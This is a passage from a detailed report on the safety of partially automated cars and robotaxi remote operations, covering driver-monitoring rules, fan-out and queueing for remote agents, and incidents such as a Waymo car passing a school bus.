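As a rough calculation, suppose owners use the automation for 15 percent of their interstate miles, in line with the Volvo trial, and nowhere else. Interstates carry about 26 percent of US traffic, so the automation would have been on for about 0.2 percent of all miles in 2023 and would be on for about 0.9 percent in 2029. Both figures are probably too low, because people also use the systems on other roads and tend to drive new cars more than old ones. Automated miles could also grow much faster than the number of cars, rising more than tenfold without any more sales if owners started using the automation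 for most of their driving.

### A simulation of the US fleet to 2050

*Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed projection of safety effects. It simulates how five packages of technology, from none to Level 2, would spread through the US fleet as prices fell and buyers became familiar with them. Its best estimate is that 54 percent of vehicles will have Level 2 by 2050, with an uncertainty interval from 28 to 70 percent.

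Researchers estimated that driver assistance of all kinds would prevent 249,000 deaths between 2021 and 2050, about 22 percent of those otherwise expected. That estimate covers emergency braking and collision warnings as well as partial automation. They assumed that total driving would grow by 1 percent a year, so they still projected about 29,000 deaths in 2050, compared with 33,000 a year at the start.

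The simulation by Naumann and colleagues cannot show whether poor monitoring will increase total risk. They drew future crashes from records of real crashes in 2017 to 2019, then calculated the probability that the technology would prevent each one, based on the type of crash, the conditions, and whether the system was on. The simulation could therefore remove crashes but could not add new ones caused by drivers who trusted the automation. They treated risky behavior such as sleeping at the wheel as an outside input, not as something that grows with use of the technology. Their estimates of how well the technology prevents crashes also rest partly on expert judgement.

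To estimate how total risk changes as automation spreads, a simulation would need to make a driver's chance of missing a failure depend on how often failures occur. Researchers do not yet have the measurements to model that relationship.

### What else could raise the risk

Drivers who rarely drive may lose skill, as Bainbridge argued for plant operators. This would raise the miss probability and worsen their manual driving. Even a small loss could matter. For example, an owner might use the automation for 4 percent of all miles and have half the usual crash rate on those miles. If all miles are otherwise equally risky, the automation prevents 2 percent of that owner's crashes. A rise of about 2 percent in the crash rate on the remaining miles would cancel the benefit.

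But someone who still drives manually 96 percent of the time is unlikely to lose much skill. Skill loss is a more serious concern for people who let the car drive almost everywhere and take over only in the situations that are hardest for it.

It is plausible that drivers lose skill as they rely on automation, but this effect has not yet been measured. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an Australian research project on skill decay in several kinds of safety-critical work. In the project's published driving experiment, a simulated drive of about six kilometres, people supervising automation rated their own awareness more highly than manual drivers did, but the car travelled further before they reacted to hazards. This shows an immediate drawback of being out of the loop, not a loss of skill. To measure lost skill, researchers would have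 to compare the manual driving of long-term automation users with that of similar people who do not use it. The researchers note that pilots retrain when they get new automation, while drivers don't have to.

Carmakers are also extending automation to harder roads. In China, the share of new electric and hybrid cars with navigation-guided assistance for city streets rose from 7.1 to 18.7 percent during 2025, according to a March report by Internet Info Agency (2026). This shift can raise the average failure rate even if the system improves on every kind of road. Suppose dangerous failures per 100,000 miles halve, from 1 to 0.5 on highways and from 10 to 5 in cities. If the share of automated miles driven in cities grows from 10 to 60 percent, the average rises from 1.9 to 3.2 failures per 100,000 miles.

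There is also more to gain on those roads, because people driving themselves crash more often there. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a presentation from IIHS and HLDI, calculates that partial automation limited to interstates could address only 7 percent of US road deaths. That is about 2,600 deaths a year at the 2025 toll, and preventing them all would require every car to have a system that was always on and never failed. Automation that works in cities could prevent many more, but drivers there have to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and turning cars, often with little time to react.

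The people supervising these cars are also changing. Among Chinese electric and hybrid cars priced below 100,000 yuan, the share with Level 2 rose from 17.4 to 37.8 percent during 2025, according to the same agency. Early buyers were often enthusiasts who chose the technology and read about its limits, whereas later buyers may get it because it comes with the car. Later buyers won't necessarily supervise worse, since new users may watch more carefully at first and people who never wanted the feature may leave it off. The studies of volunteers described earlier included too few such drivers to settle the question.

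### One fault in many cars

A million cars running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day, which is very unlikely with a million human drivers. The simple model doesn't show this possibility because it gives only the expected number of crashes.

Suppose each of a million cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure each year. If the failures are independent, there will be about 1,000 of them every year. If instead a single fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of affecting every car at once, the expected number is also 1,000 a year. But on average, only one year in 1,000 would have any failures, and that year would have a million. Drivers would have had no practice at catching the fault, and emergency services would have to respond to all the failures at once.

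The BlueCruise distraction timer that the NTSB criticised is a milder, documented example of a shared weakness, since it was a design choice and not a defect in one car. Such a weakness leads to a crash only when a distracted driver meets a hazard that the car does not handle, so the crashes happen one at a time and can look unrelated.

A simultaneous failure across a fleet is hypothetical so far, and no one has measured its probability. It becomes more plausible when a company can send new software to all its cars within days. But this also makes shared faults easier to fix than human habits, because one correction can reach every car. Releasing updates to a small share of cars first would limit the damage from a bad one, although a small trial could easily miss a fault that appears once in 10 million miles.

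### What could lower the risk

Better monitoring of drivers would directly reduce the miss probability. If it had kept that probability at 0.1 in the original example, total crashes would have halved instead of rising 2.5 times. It is uncertain whether existing monitoring systems can do this, since the Munich participants came close to crashing despite camera-based reminders.

Rules may also help. From January 2027, China will enforce a safety standard for Level 2 systems that requires user training and data recording, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). If the authorities share the data, researchers could eventually use them to measure failures and misses separately.

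Nobody in a Level 4 car is expected to catch a failure, so the model's miss probability becomes 1. A Level 4 car is therefore safer than a supervised one only if its failure rate is lower than the supervised car's failure rate multiplied by the driver's miss probability. If a supervised car fails dangerously every 500,000 miles and its driver misses half the failures, the Level 4 car has to go more than a million miles between dangerous failures. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that this kind of reliability is achievable in selected cities.

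Even a rapid move to Level 4 would leave many cars on the road that drivers must supervise. The Chinese roadmap projects Level 4 functions in all new connected cars by 2040, but the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. If cars keep lasting that long, many of the Level 2 cars sold in 2030 will still need an attentive driver in the 2040s. Level 4 fleets also still depend on people for some decisions, and one person working remotely may be responsible for many vehicles.

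## People who supervise robot fleets from a distance

A driverless taxi or truck sometimes needs a person's help, for example to judge whether it may drive around a blocked lane. Companies give this work to staff in operations centres, where one person can serve many vehicles. Whether these staff face the same problems as drivers who supervise partially automated cars depends on which of three jobs they do. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) calls these jobs remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving.

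In remote monitoring, a person watches information from one or more vehicles and has to notice when something is wrong. This is the remote task most like supervising a Level 2 car, and people fail at it in the same way when their attention drifts. A person monitoring several vehicles may also miss a problem in one while paying attention to another.

In remote assistance, a vehicle sends a request when it detects that it needs help. A remote worker answers a question or suggests a path, but the vehicle still does the driving. Nobody has to stay vigilant for hours, but the vehicle gets no help with problems it doesn't detect, and the answer can come late or be wrong.

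In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link. A delayed or lost signal matters far more here than in the other two jobs, and one person can hardly drive two vehicles at once.

### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula:

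fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. If each robot runs for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one operator can handle 90/10 + 1 = 10 robots, a number called the fan-out. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep working, and the operator returns to each robot just as its 90 seconds run out.

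This operator is busy every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the operator would supervise seven robots instead of ten.

Neglect time and interaction time are also hard to know in advance. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. This consistently overestimated it, because users stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of it. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which one to help next and then remember what it was doing.

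### When requests collide

The formula assumes that robots need help one after another, but real requests sometimes come together. Suppose 100 vehicles each need a minute of help once an hour on average. The fan-out is 59/1 + 1 = 60 vehicles per operator, so two operators should have capacity to spare. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives a different picture:

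average wait = probability of having to wait / (requests the operators can answer per minute − requests arriving per minute)

With two operators, 76 percent of requests have to wait. The operators can answer 2 requests per minute and 1.67 arrive, so the average wait is 0.76/0.33, or about 2.3 minutes.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
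|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 2.3 minutes |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 42% | 10% | 3 seconds |

Adding a third operator cuts the average wait by about 90 percent, although the operators are then idle almost half the time. If a company trims this idle time to save money, waits will barely change at first and then rise suddenly. With three operators, a 50 percent rise in requests lengthens the average wait from 13 to 84 seconds, and if requests double, three people cannot keep up.

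One remedy is to let robots carry on alone instead of queuing for the operator. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models a team in which each robot weighs the wait against the risk of failing without help, and the robots can learn together how to make that choice. This shortens the queue, but the robots make more mistakes on their own.

### Experiments with several drones

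Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned missions by themselves, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. A drone could be left waiting because the operator was busy with another one or hadn't noticed that it needed attention. These waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed.

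Adding these waits to the interaction time gives a lower fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of 10 seconds would reduce the fan-out from 10 to 5.5. In the experiment, the correction cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much help the operators had from software.

More assistance did not always help. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. The smallest cut, 36 percent, came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but even with the most automated version, drones were left waiting for someone to notice them.

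Colley and colleagues ran a simulation in which 23 people remotely guided between one and four cars through roadworks, with two minutes to deal with all of them. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance got worse, and pilot tests had shown that four cars were already highly demanding. They preferred choosing from ready-made paths and resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path with a mouse. The interface therefore affects how many cars one person can serve.

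A real operator may spend most of a shift with too little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated drones for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, the simulation required input 5 percent of the time, but people made themselves busy for 11 percent.

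The top scorer was attentive most of the time. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the experiment but scored only 1 percent lower, apparently because they checked back at regular intervals. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

The experiment shows that someone can look away often and still do well when the work comes in occasional, manageable pieces, but it is weak evidence about a hazard that lasts three seconds. MIT News goes too far in presenting the result as evidence that distractions may improve performance, because the researchers did not assign distractions to anyone, and people who were distracted a third of the time were still more attentive than the average participant.

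### What robotaxi and truck companies disclose

In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US senator Edward Markey. All seven rely mainly on remote assistance. The table shows four of them.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (robotaxis) | Answer questions and suggest paths | Nine-hour shifts |
| Tesla (robotaxis) | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
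| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Twelve-hour shifts, day or night |
| May Mobility (shared vehicles) | Suggest or approve driving choices | Under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo also withheld its official ratio of operators to vehicles, but its published figures are enough to calculate an upper limit on the average help time per ride. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Those agents worked about 11,800 hours a week, while the cars provided over 400,000 rides. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have spent at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride.

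The agents worked too few hours to have been secretly driving the cars. At an average speed of 30 mph, the fleet's four million weekly miles would take more than 130,000 hours, about 11 times the hours the agents worked. The figures cannot show whether a typical ride needed a minute of help or none.

For comparison, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary quoted by Human Progress. The two ratios probably describe different jobs, because someone who must watch cars continuously can cover only a few, while an agent who waits for requests can serve dozens.

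Waymo's agents also benefit from working as one large pool. If each of 3,000 cars needed a minute of help once an hour, and any of the 70 agents could provide it, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. (The real pool is less flexible, because agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for.)

### The San Francisco power cut

A large pool of agents can handle requests that coincide by chance, but it copes poorly when a single event affects many cars. In December 2025, a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

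The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area and had the cars pull over.

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asked for help every ten minutes, 100 requests would arrive per minute. If each request took one minute to handle, 70 agents could handle only 70 of them, and a backlog would start growing by 30 cars a minute.

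According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who handles requests in order of arrival could spend time on a car that is still blocked by another.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car could have behaved as designed while the fleet as a whole failed. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce the backlog next time, but it also removes a human check. Whether the check was worth keeping depends on how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed.

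Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a different safeguard in its letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars off the road works even when every agent is busy, as long as the company does it before the cars get stuck.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

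The account comes from NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the agent may have made an ordinary mistake. But the car had correctly stopped, and it would probably have stayed there if the agent had given the right answer.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, though the assurance is more plausible for some advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But when the car requests help interpreting a flashing light, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

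Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw a delayed picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain this error. The agent may have seen a delayed picture, but the NTSB has not reported one.

Eleven days later, a nine-year-old ran into the road from between stopped cars in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had no role before the collision. Waymo told Markey that it does not design remote assistance to help avoid collisions in real time.

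### Delay and remote driving

A short delay matters much more when a remote agent is steering a car than when the agent is taking several seconds to answer a question for a stopped one. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres, whose agents do not drive the cars. If a remote driver had the same delay in each direction, the car would travel an extra 16 metres at 70 mph, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, before responding to a hazard, not counting the distance covered during the driver's reaction time.

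Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and others, who concluded that a remote person can safely take over only when the vehicle has stopped or is moving at less than 10 mph. Tesla similarly lets its remote staff take control only at 2 mph or less, and they cannot then exceed 10 mph. Waymo's remote agents can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training.

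### Monitors and safety drivers on board

Some companies also put an employee in the car. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. The monitor has a better view than a remote agent and no transmission delay, but lacks the ordinary driving controls. The monitor also has to watch continuously, so the research on vigilance applies more directly to this job than to answering requests remotely. Tesla's letter to Markey covers the remote staff but does not mention the onboard monitors, so it does not show how often they had to intervene.

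NHTSA's February 2026 analysis does not fill this gap because it left out ordinary Level 2 cars. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Despite the title, these were crashes of vehicles with Level 4 or 5 systems that had been on within the previous 30 seconds, plus a few Level 3 prototypes.

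Over the whole period, about 72 percent of light-vehicle crashes involved a vehicle without a safety driver. That share rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in 2025. Espeland attributes the growing number of these crashes to more driving and makes no safety claims. Without mileage for each group, the counts cannot show whether safety drivers prevent crashes. They also do not identify which crashes involved a remote agent.

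According to the crash descriptions, in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the other vehicle hit the automated one 94 percent of the time. But in 144 crashes the automated vehicle drove into something in front of it, usually a stationary object such as debris. One car hit a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. If the car had not detected the chain, nothing would have prompted it to request help, however many remote agents were available.

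### How far the findings about drivers carry over

Remote assistance provides no backup for a failure the car does not detect, however good the agents are. The research on drivers therefore applies most to people who monitor vehicles continuously, and less to those who answer requests.

The same problem could still affect agents who approve plans that the car proposes. If the plans are almost always right, agents may come to expect that and approve a bad one, much as drivers expect the car to brake. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could add to the pressure to answer quickly. None of the experiments above tested whether agents make this mistake. A company could test it by mixing recorded requests that agents should reject into their normal work.

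Employers can keep people attentive in ways that carmakers can't. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and records agents' screens. Training should help too. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, note that everyday users are more prone than trained safety drivers to mistaken expectations of a system. But the operator in the Tempe crash was also paid and trained, so these measures have to be enforced. The variety of the work may also help. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, point out that people who supervise several drones switch between tasks, unlike observers in a standard vigilance experiment.

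Remote staff have a poorer view than drivers because they see only what the cameras show, and they cannot feel the vehicle move. In a study described by Colley and colleagues, 15 people who monitored ten automated trucks complained that they lacked information, including a view all around the vehicle. An agent who answers a request also has not followed the trip, and may have only a few seconds to build the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

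A vehicle that can stop by itself makes up for much of this, because the agent has time to look. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The benefit depends on where the vehicle stops. A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction holds up traffic, but one stopped in a fast lane at night is the same kind of hazard that the two BlueCruise drivers failed to avoid.

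## Tests of ways to keep drivers attentive

Carmakers and researchers have tried reminders, shared steering, training and displays to keep drivers attentive while they supervise the car. Most of the tests measured where drivers looked or what they did with their hands, but a driver can look at the road and still miss a hazard. A few tests staged hazards, but noticing more hazards in an experiment does not guarantee fewer crashes, and no test covered enough driving to show an effect on crashes on real roads.

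### How a car decides when to warn

An attention reminder needs a rule for how much inattention should trigger it. The simplest rules measure how long the driver's hands have been off the wheel. Carsten and colleagues describe the international rule for hands-on systems as it stood in 2023. It required the car to show a visual warning after 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel, add a sound after another 15, and stop steering after another 30. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 1.9 km in that minute.

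Systems that track gaze can react much faster, but their effectiveness depends heavily on what resets the timer. For example, even a brief glance at the road restarted the Mach-E's five-second timer. After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB concluded that monitoring systems need to evaluate the pattern of glances over a longer period.

Under Euro NCAP's rules (2023), a driver counts as distracted after looking away for three seconds at once. Repeated shorter looks also count if they add up to too much time, and the example of a suitable limit is a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. In that example, the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds.

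Suppose a driver repeatedly looks away for 1.5 seconds and back at the road for 0.4 seconds, much as the San Antonio driver did. The five-second timer never gets past 1.5 seconds, so the car never warns the driver. Under the cumulative rule, six rounds take 6 × 1.9 = 11.4 seconds and include 6 × 1.5 = 9 seconds of looking away. The driver reaches the ten-second limit one second into the seventh glance, so the warning comes after 12.4 seconds.

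By then, a car at 70 mph has travelled about 390 metres. A warning at that point is far better than none, but it is too late for a hazard that comes into view just as the pattern begins.

The table shows when each rule would first warn a driver who keeps repeating the same pattern.

| Pattern | Share of time looking away | Five-second timer, reset by any look | Three- and ten-second limits, reset by a two-second look | Three- and ten-second limits, no reset |
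|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s away, 0.4 s back | 79% | Never | 12.4 s | 12.4 s |
| 2.9 s away, 2 s back | 59% | Never | Never | 16 s |
| 4 s away, 4 s back | 50% | Never | 3 s | 3 s |

Even with the two-second reset, a driver could look away from the road for well over half the time without getting a warning. If the reset were removed, the system would warn this driver, but it would also give more warnings to people who had looked at the road properly between glances. Drivers who get many warnings that seem pointless may stop taking them seriously.

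Manufacturers could always justify a different rule to replace the two-second figure, and Euro NCAP has since dropped it. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) keeps the ten-second total and sets the limit for a single glance at between three and four seconds. A run of short glances now ends when the driver has looked at the road for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation".

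Manufacturers declare how long that is. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the tester then keeps each look at the road shorter than the declared time and checks that the car gives the warning. This verifies that the car follows its manufacturer's rule, but not that the rule is good. If a manufacturer declared 0.4 seconds, the driver in the first row would again get no warning, even though 0.4 seconds is probably too short for anyone to fully interpret a road.

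Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) lets manufacturers extend a three-second limit to 4.5 seconds when partial automation is on, as long as the warnings depend on the situation. For example, the car might warn earlier when a pedestrian is present or when it is within three seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead.

This makes some sense, since a car that stays in its lane by itself can tolerate a longer glance away from the road. But the car can shorten the limit only for hazards it has detected. If its sensors miss a stopped vehicle, the driver keeps the longer limit when an early warning would help most.

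The test for phone use has a similar gap. To earn full points, a car must detect that the driver is looking at a phone in various positions, including some in front of the windscreen, but the test excludes the central part of the driver's view. A car could therefore pass even if it can't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB found this weakness after the Philadelphia crash.

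Euro NCAP is stricter about cameras that cannot see the driver. A partially automated system can earn points for monitoring visual distraction only if it switches off within ten seconds of the monitoring failing, for example when something completely blocks the camera. Systems that detect hands only through steering force get no points for monitoring hands.

### What drivers learned from Autopilot's reminders

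In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond to reminders over time. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The cars had cabin cameras, but at the time Autopilot used only the force on the steering wheel to estimate attention.

The car first alerted the driver silently, with a message to apply slight force to the wheel and a flashing blue light on the screen. After up to 15 seconds without a response, it added one tone, then two, and then a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Occasionally it skipped some steps.

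The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage.

| Week | Initial alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers received 26 percent more alerts per mile that stopped at the initial stage than in the first week, and 64 percent fewer that escalated. If the reminders had not influenced drivers, both rates should have risen, because drivers who left the wheel alone more often would also have reached the later stages more often. The drop in escalated alerts despite the rise in initial ones suggests that drivers learned to respond before the unpleasant part of the sequence.

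Drivers did not become more attentive in other ways. In the periods around initial alerts, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving and looking down or over their shoulder each rose by 9 points. They still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel after an alert began, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner after it ended than before.

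Multiplying the number of alerts by their average length gives about 62 minutes of alerts in the first week and 60 in the fourth. Escalated sequences accounted for 12 of those minutes in the first week and 2 in the fourth. The safeguard shortened the worst episodes, but drivers used the time it allowed them more often. This is probably an improvement, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. But Mueller and colleagues staged no hazards and did not examine crashes, so they could not test whether the drivers became safer.

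There was also no comparison group without reminders. The drivers were getting used to both an unfamiliar car and Autopilot, and some early escalations may have happened because they did not yet understand what the alerts meant.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the results depend heavily on that person. Lockouts became rarer over the month, which is consistent with deterrence, but the decline mostly reflects how that one driver changed. Three drivers tried to reactivate Autopilot after a lockout, in two cases after only two seconds. They may have missed the lockout message, misunderstood it or hoped it was wrong.

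Lockouts might still be most useful for this kind of driver, since people who supervise properly will rarely experience one. Euro NCAP awards up to four bonus points to systems that lock drivers out for the rest of a journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. But it caps the total for monitoring distraction at 20 points, and a car can reach that cap without a lockout.

Two other findings count against reminders based on steering force. In about half of the initial alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel before the alert. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts the researchers could check. These drivers were touching the wheel as Tesla required, but without enough force for the sensor to register.

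The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before an initial alert, but only 56 percent of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the screen. A typical initial alert lasted three seconds, so it reduced the time spent looking at the road and mirrors by about 0.6 seconds. That loss is minor if the driver was staring at a phone, but it brings no benefit if the driver was already watching the road with a hand resting on the wheel.

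Adding sounds or vibrations to visual warnings can help, because drivers who are looking elsewhere cannot see a message on the screen. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to respond when a warning engaged several senses at once. Takeover requests can use the same cues, but the cues cannot help when the system fails without issuing a request.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

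A camera can show where a driver is looking, but not what the driver takes in. In 2023, Carsten and colleagues doubted that existing monitoring systems could reliably detect inattention. Mental distraction can even make a driver's gaze seem more attentive. Victor, Harbluk and Engström found in 2005 that drivers looked at the centre of the road more during a demanding listening task.

Some drivers in the Volvo and Munich experiments crashed or came close to crashing despite attention reminders, which supports the objection. Cameras cannot prove that drivers are thinking about the traffic, but that is not their only purpose.

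A driver who is looking elsewhere will miss most sudden hazards, whatever they are thinking about. Suppose drivers look away 30 percent of the time, and miss every failure that occurs then and 20 percent of those that occur while they are watching. They would miss 44 percent of failures overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44). A camera-based system that always kept their eyes on the road would reduce this to 20 percent, preventing more than half of the misses.

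The benefit would be smaller if drivers already looked away mainly when the road was safe, as some of the naturalistic studies suggest, or if reminders led drivers to daydream instead of looking away. Real systems are also far from perfect, so the calculation is a reason to test cameras but doesn't estimate their actual benefit.

Cameras may be able to detect some signs of mind-wandering. In a 2026 experiment in Japan, drivers who moved their gaze around the scene in a more structured way reported less mind-wandering. That correlation comes from 55 people, and even if it holds on average, it may be too unreliable to trigger a warning for an individual driver. Sleep is easier to detect because the eyes close. Euro NCAP counts a driver as asleep after three seconds with eyes closed and gives points for detecting closures of one to two seconds.

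The car can also respond to distraction without relying on the driver to change. Euro NCAP awards points if collision warnings or emergency braking activate at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver looks away. At 70 mph, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. Braking hard 6 metres sooner would turn a 30 mph impact into one at about 21 mph. This works regardless of what the driver is thinking, but only if the car has detected the obstacle.

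### Letting the driver steer

Reminders come after the driver's attention has lapsed. Another approach is to give drivers something to do, so they have a reason to stay involved. Many systems already let the driver make small steering corrections, for instance to keep away from a truck in the next lane. In a cooperative system, lane centering stays on during such a correction, but in other systems it stops and the driver may have to switch it on again.

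IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had cooperative systems, which allow some manual steering, while General Motors and Tesla owners did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make and said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

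In a video of a clear road, owners of cooperative systems were 36 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side, but both groups gave similar answers about whether they would keep their hands off the wheel. In a second video, a pickup towing a loaded trailer drove right next to the lane line, and owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. In a third, the pickup was also weaving, and they were 48 percent less likely to say so.

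An obvious explanation is that drivers avoid steering if they would then have to reactivate the system. The difference between hands-free and hands-on systems can't explain the result, because each group included one make with each type. The groups also gave similar answers about what they do with their hands on a clear road, which suggests that Ford and Nissan owners aren't just more cautious about everything.

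But owners chose their cars, and the four makes differ in many ways besides steering. The survey also measured intentions rather than behavior. People watching a video of a weaving trailer know they are supposed to say they would take the wheel, and saying so is easy. The results are a good reason to run an experiment in which researchers assign drivers to each type of steering, but they don't prove that cooperative steering improves supervision.

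The same survey supports a stronger safety argument for cooperative steering. Most owners believed their system kept steering with them during a correction, even if it actually stopped. That belief makes accidental cancellations, like those in NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes, harder to notice. A system that keeps steering, or reliably resumes, would work the way most drivers already expect, so their safety would not depend on noticing a change.

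Euro NCAP tests how lane centering responds to the driver's steering by having the driver swerve around an imaginary pothole at 72 km/h. A system gets full points for steering force if the driver needs little force, or at most a third more than with lane centering off, and no points if the force more than doubles. The system's response is worth four times as many points, and includes whether it keeps assisting during the manoeuvre and resumes by itself after a lane change. A car that resists less should also address the complaint of participants in George and colleagues' study, who felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering.

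Drivers can cooperate with the automation without losing confidence in it. In a study from Delft, drivers overruled the lane centering about three times a minute, but these conflicts did not affect how much they trusted the system. They acknowledged that they needed to monitor it and said they would not do more secondary tasks than in manual driving. The study shows that people can stay active while using the automation, but it does not show that they catch more of its failures.

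In a 1996 flight simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Participants caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed than they had before. A car could similarly ask its driver to steer for a few minutes every half hour. But each takeover would add risk, which might outweigh the benefit.

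Requiring drivers only to hold the wheel is less promising, since experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps. A driver holding a wheel that moves by itself still has little to decide.

### Instruction and experience

If drivers miss failures because they trust the car too much, explaining its limits should help. The Japanese experiment tested this with 55 drivers who had no hands-on experience of Level 2 systems. The researchers randomly assigned each driver to receive minimal instructions, an explanation of what the system can do and how it works, or an explanation of its limits and when to intervene. The drivers then supervised an automated highway drive for 15 minutes and had to take over at the end.

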